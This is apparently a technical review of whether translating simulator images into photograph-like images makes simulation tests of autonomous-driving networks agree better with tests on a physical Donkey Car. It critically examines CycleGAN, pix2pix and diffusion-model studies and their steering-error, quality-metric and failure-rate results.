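In the four-setup study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulator images alone were enough to make a driving network fail in a scenario that it always completed with real images. Testers who want to stay in simulation can try to avoid such false alarms by using a second neural network to make each simulator frame look like a photograph. This helps only if it changes which roads the driving network fails on and makes those failures more like the physical car's. There is evidence that altered images change the failures, but hardly any that they make them more like the physical car's, because most researchers have compared steering on single images.

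### Photographs and their simulated copies

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeats and extends a 2020 experiment by Haq and colleagues that compared real driving images with scenes from the PreScan simulator. Haq and colleagues paired a real sequence with a simulated one if a network's steering differed by less than 2.5 degrees on average between the two, so the paired images could look quite different. In one pair, a shadow hid the right-hand lane line in the simulated image but not in the real one.

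Stocco and colleagues used an image translator instead. They drove the physical Donkey Car by hand to record 31 sequences with 7,906 images, and a CycleGAN turned each photograph into an image in the simulator's style. Two networks from the Udacity competition, Chauffeur and Autumn, then processed both versions without driving. The researchers had trained one copy of each network on simulator images and another on real ones. For each sequence they calculated the mean absolute error:

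MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

Here yᵢ is the human driver's steering for image i, f(xᵢ) is the network's, and n is the number of images. The table compares the errors on the photographs with those on their simulated copies:

| Network | Trained on | Average difference in MAE | Sequences with a difference below 0.1 | Sequences with a negligible effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | simulator images | 0.01 | 68% | 71% |
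| Chauffeur | simulator images | 0.02 | 100% | 87% |
| Autumn | real images | 0.06 | 39% | 39% |
| Chauffeur | real images | 0.02 | 90% | 94% |

The averages make the match look closer than it was. In Autumn, 32% of sequences differ by at least 0.1, so the average size of the difference must be at least 0.03. An average of 0.01 is possible only if differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The effect sizes in the last column are derived from the paper's detailed counts. In the text, Stocco and colleagues report "negligible differences" in 84%, 68%, 55% and 77% of sequences, but those are the shares without a statistically significant difference. In 54 of the 88 sequences without a significant difference, the test had less than the 80% power they had aimed for, so it could have missed one.

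The results for the network copies trained on real images are the most relevant to a team that wants to test its physical car's network in a simulator. Chauffeur steered almost the same on both versions of the images, but Autumn's error changed by 0.1 or more in most sequences. With the older way of pairing images, the change was below 0.1 in 74% of Autumn's sequences, a larger share than with translation. However, that method had selected pairs on which the network steered alike, and the distributions of errors still differed strongly in 30 of 31 sequences.

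The experiment also translated photographs into the simulator's style, whereas testers need the reverse. The translated photographs keep the real camera's position, tilt and framing. The experiment therefore shows how much a change of visual style affects steering, but not whether a simulator frame made to look real can stand in for a photograph.

### Steering errors just before a failure

Low error on single images does not guarantee safe driving. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues argued that nobody can trace how small steering errors lead to a failure on the road. The replication study tested this link in the simulator and on the physical car, but without translated images.

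The researchers tested each of the four trained networks with 18 image corruptions, one per lap, and all 72 laps ended in a failure. For each failure, they examined the preceding three seconds, or 63 frames. They matched each frame to the most similar training image from the same part of the track and took the human's steering for that image as correct. An average error of 0.1 or more counted as a warning.

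In the simulator, this check gave a warning before 16 of Autumn's 18 failures and all 18 of Chauffeur's, with no false alarms on 18 stretches of normal driving for each network. On the physical car, it caught 16 of Autumn's failures and, according to the text and the column totals, all 18 of Chauffeur's, although one table entry gives 16. It raised four false alarms for Autumn and five for Chauffeur. In some of these, the network drove differently from the human, for example by steering into a left-hand bend a few frames earlier. The normal stretches for each network came from a single lap, so the false-alarm rates are rough.

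When the researchers averaged the error over the whole lap instead, as Haq and colleagues had done, they missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures in the simulator and 9 of Chauffeur's. The errors were concentrated shortly before the car left the track, so good driving elsewhere lowered the average.

This weakens the evidence from the 31 translated sequences, which all came from a human driving normally. A translator could reproduce those images well and still distort the view from a car that is drifting towards the edge. Testers would learn more by comparing translated and real images from the last seconds before a failure, but they can identify those frames only after the car has failed.

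### Scoring translations by their effect on steering

People usually judge a translated image by how real it looks, but this is a poor guide to how a network will steer on it. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) checked 13 existing quality scores against network behaviour. They translated simulator images to look like photographs, which is the direction testers need.

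The researchers trained DAVE-2 on 7,905 real Donkey Car images, then ran it on 197 simulator frames, their translations and the real photographs they had matched to the frames by hand. The frames cover about nine seconds of driving, or roughly one lap. CycleGAN and pix2pix produced the translations. Pix2pix learns from matched pairs, in this case photographs and maps that mark which pixels are road. CycleGAN trained for about 2.4 hours and pix2pix for 23, and the researchers saved a version of each after about 10%, 50% and 90% of training.

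DAVE-2's steering errors were statistically indistinguishable from those on real photographs for three of the six versions: the two later versions of CycleGAN and the middle version of pix2pix. The last version of pix2pix did not meet this standard despite more than nine additional hours of training. When the experiment was repeated with a network that detects vehicles, only the last CycleGAN version met it. A translator that works for one driving task may therefore not work for another.

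None of the existing scores predicted steering errors reliably for both translators. The average squared difference between pixels correlated with steering error at 0.34 to 0.45 for CycleGAN's images but only 0.07 to 0.12 for pix2pix's. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, had a correlation of 0.64. But FID gives one value for each translator, so this correlation appears to come from only six points, in which case it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

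Lambertenghi and Stocco then built a score based only on the road. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the simulator image and in its translation, and the score measures how much the two shapes differ. Its correlation with the steering error was between 0.31 and 0.44 for all six versions, which makes it the most consistent score. However, it accounts for only about 10% to 19% of the variation in steering error from image to image. A tester could use it to discard bad translations but not to predict how the network will steer.

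### Diffusion models in the driving loop

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) put images altered by diffusion models into the driving loop. These models generate an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. The altered images show conditions the Udacity simulator lacks, such as a forest or a dust storm, so they do not copy any particular real road.

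The study compared three methods. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "add trees". Inpainting keeps the road pixels and redraws everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that reworks the whole inpainted image, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road and background fit together.

A program compared the road's shape before and after each change and rejected images that scored below 0.9 on a version of the road-only score in which 1 means identical. To check the program, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of images, and at least two-thirds of the viewers agreed on 87 of them. The program had accepted 51 of these 87, but people judged that three of the 51 showed a different road. The reported error of 3% is those three as a share of all 87 pairs. Among the accepted images, which are the ones a network would get, the error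 is about 6%.

Diffusion models are too slow to run at every step of a drive, and their output can differ quite a lot between consecutive frames. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN for each method and condition to imitate the diffusion model's output. The CycleGANs took 12 milliseconds per image.

Four networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a vision transformer) then drove in nine conditions with each method, 108 runs in total. These are the results by method:

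| Method | Diffusion images rejected | Time per diffusion image | Failures while driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 0.9 s | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 1.2 s | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 2.2 s | 92 |

The networks left the road or hit something 600 times on the altered images, compared with 31 times in the simulator's own conditions. Much of this difference may be because the altered images were tested in more runs. If the simulator's own conditions were night, rain, snow and fog, they were tested in only 16 runs, and the networks failed about three times as often per run on the altered images.

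With altered images, the networks failed in up to 87.5% of the track's sectors, compared with at most 17.5% in the simulator's own conditions. But more than two-thirds of the failures on altered images came from instruction editing, whose images people rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that such images may mislead the networks even when the road has kept its shape, so many of these failures may be false alarms. The vision transformer's failures were spread more evenly across the three methods, at 49, 33 and 46. Changes to the background alone seem to be enough to disturb it.

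After the researchers retrained the networks on a mix of original and altered images, errors in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, which is some evidence that the altered images exposed real weaknesses. All of this took place in simulation, and nobody has checked whether any of the 600 failures recurs on a physical car.

### Lane edges, flicker and delay

When a simulator uses translated images, the translator redraws each frame from the simulator, and the network steers by the lane in the redrawn frame. The simulator then moves the car and measures its cross-track error from the original lane rather than the redrawn one.

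Suppose a car strays at most 1.9 metres from the lane centre on a bend, and the limit is 2.2 metres. If the translator draws the lane 0.4 metres too far to the outside, the car may stray 2.3 metres and fail, although the network steered correctly for the image it received. An error of the same size to the inside may let the car pass on a road where it would otherwise have strayed 2.4 metres.

A road-shape check might not catch an error of this size. If its score works like the overlap of two areas, shifting an 8-metre-wide road by 0.4 metres gives 7.6 / 8.4 ≈ 0.90, about the threshold that Baresi and colleagues used. The check could also miss a line between the two lanes that the translator erased, because Lambertenghi and Stocco count lane markings as part of the road. A missing line matters little on the Donkey Car's track, where the car follows the middle of the road, but much more on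 two-lane roads where the car has to stay on the right.

Translation also takes time. Baresi and colleagues paused the simulator while their translator worked, so the delay did not affect the driving. It lengthened a test by only about 2%, partly because each simulation step already took 471 milliseconds. In a simulator that runs in real time at 20 frames a second, the 12 milliseconds needed for translation would take a quarter of the time available for each frame, and a car at 30 km/h would travel an extra 10 centimetres before each command arrived. With three larger camera images in CARLA, translation took 82 milliseconds, which is longer than a whole frame, and the car would travel 68 centimetres in that time. These times come from a server with two high-end graphics cards.

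A real car driving on simulated images cannot be paused while each image is translated, so it keeps driving on an old command. At top speed, the Donkey Car would travel less than 2 centimetres during the 12 milliseconds the translator needs, but 3 metres during the 2.2 seconds a diffusion model needs.

### What translation leaves unchanged

Translation can reduce differences in colour, texture, lighting and background, but only if the translator has learned from photographs of the right place. In the second room Lambertenghi and colleagues tested, their network failed on the real track but not in simulation. A translator trained on photographs of the first lab would have made the simulated second room look like the first lab, and the failures would probably still not have appeared in simulation.

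A translator that works on one frame at a time also cannot add the right amount of motion blur, because it has no information about how fast the car is moving or turning.

Changing the simulator's images does not change how the simulated car responds to commands. It cannot reproduce the physical Donkey Car's uneven steering, for example, or the effects of tyre grip, battery voltage and delays in the steering motor. Image translation can even widen the gap between simulated and real handling if it makes a road look icy while the simulated tyres still grip as if it were dry. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain for this reason.

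A translator may therefore remove false alarms caused by unfamiliar images, but not false confidence caused by a simulated car that handles too well. It could also make test results less accurate if two errors had been cancelling each other out, for example if strange images made a network steer too weakly in a simulator whose car turns too sharply.

Few researchers measure how more realistic images affect test results. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 41 studies that generate or alter sensor data or scenes to narrow the reality gap, 14 of them with diffusion models and 12 with networks like CycleGAN. Of the 235 studies surveyed, 18 report FID or a similar image score, and only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. They warn that better images can leave driving behaviour unchanged, and that a small timing difference can reverse a verdict near the limit. They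 list one study, by Pahk and colleagues, that tested a lane-keeping assistant with real camera hardware after translating the simulator's images.

A direct test would have one network, trained only on photographs, drive the same roads three times: in the simulator with plain images, in the simulator with translated images, and on the physical car. If translation works, the simulator's failures and passes should match the physical car's more often with translated images than with plain ones. Lambertenghi and Stocco named driving tests in a simulator as their next step, but the physical car would still be needed to show whether the translated images made the results more accurate or just different.
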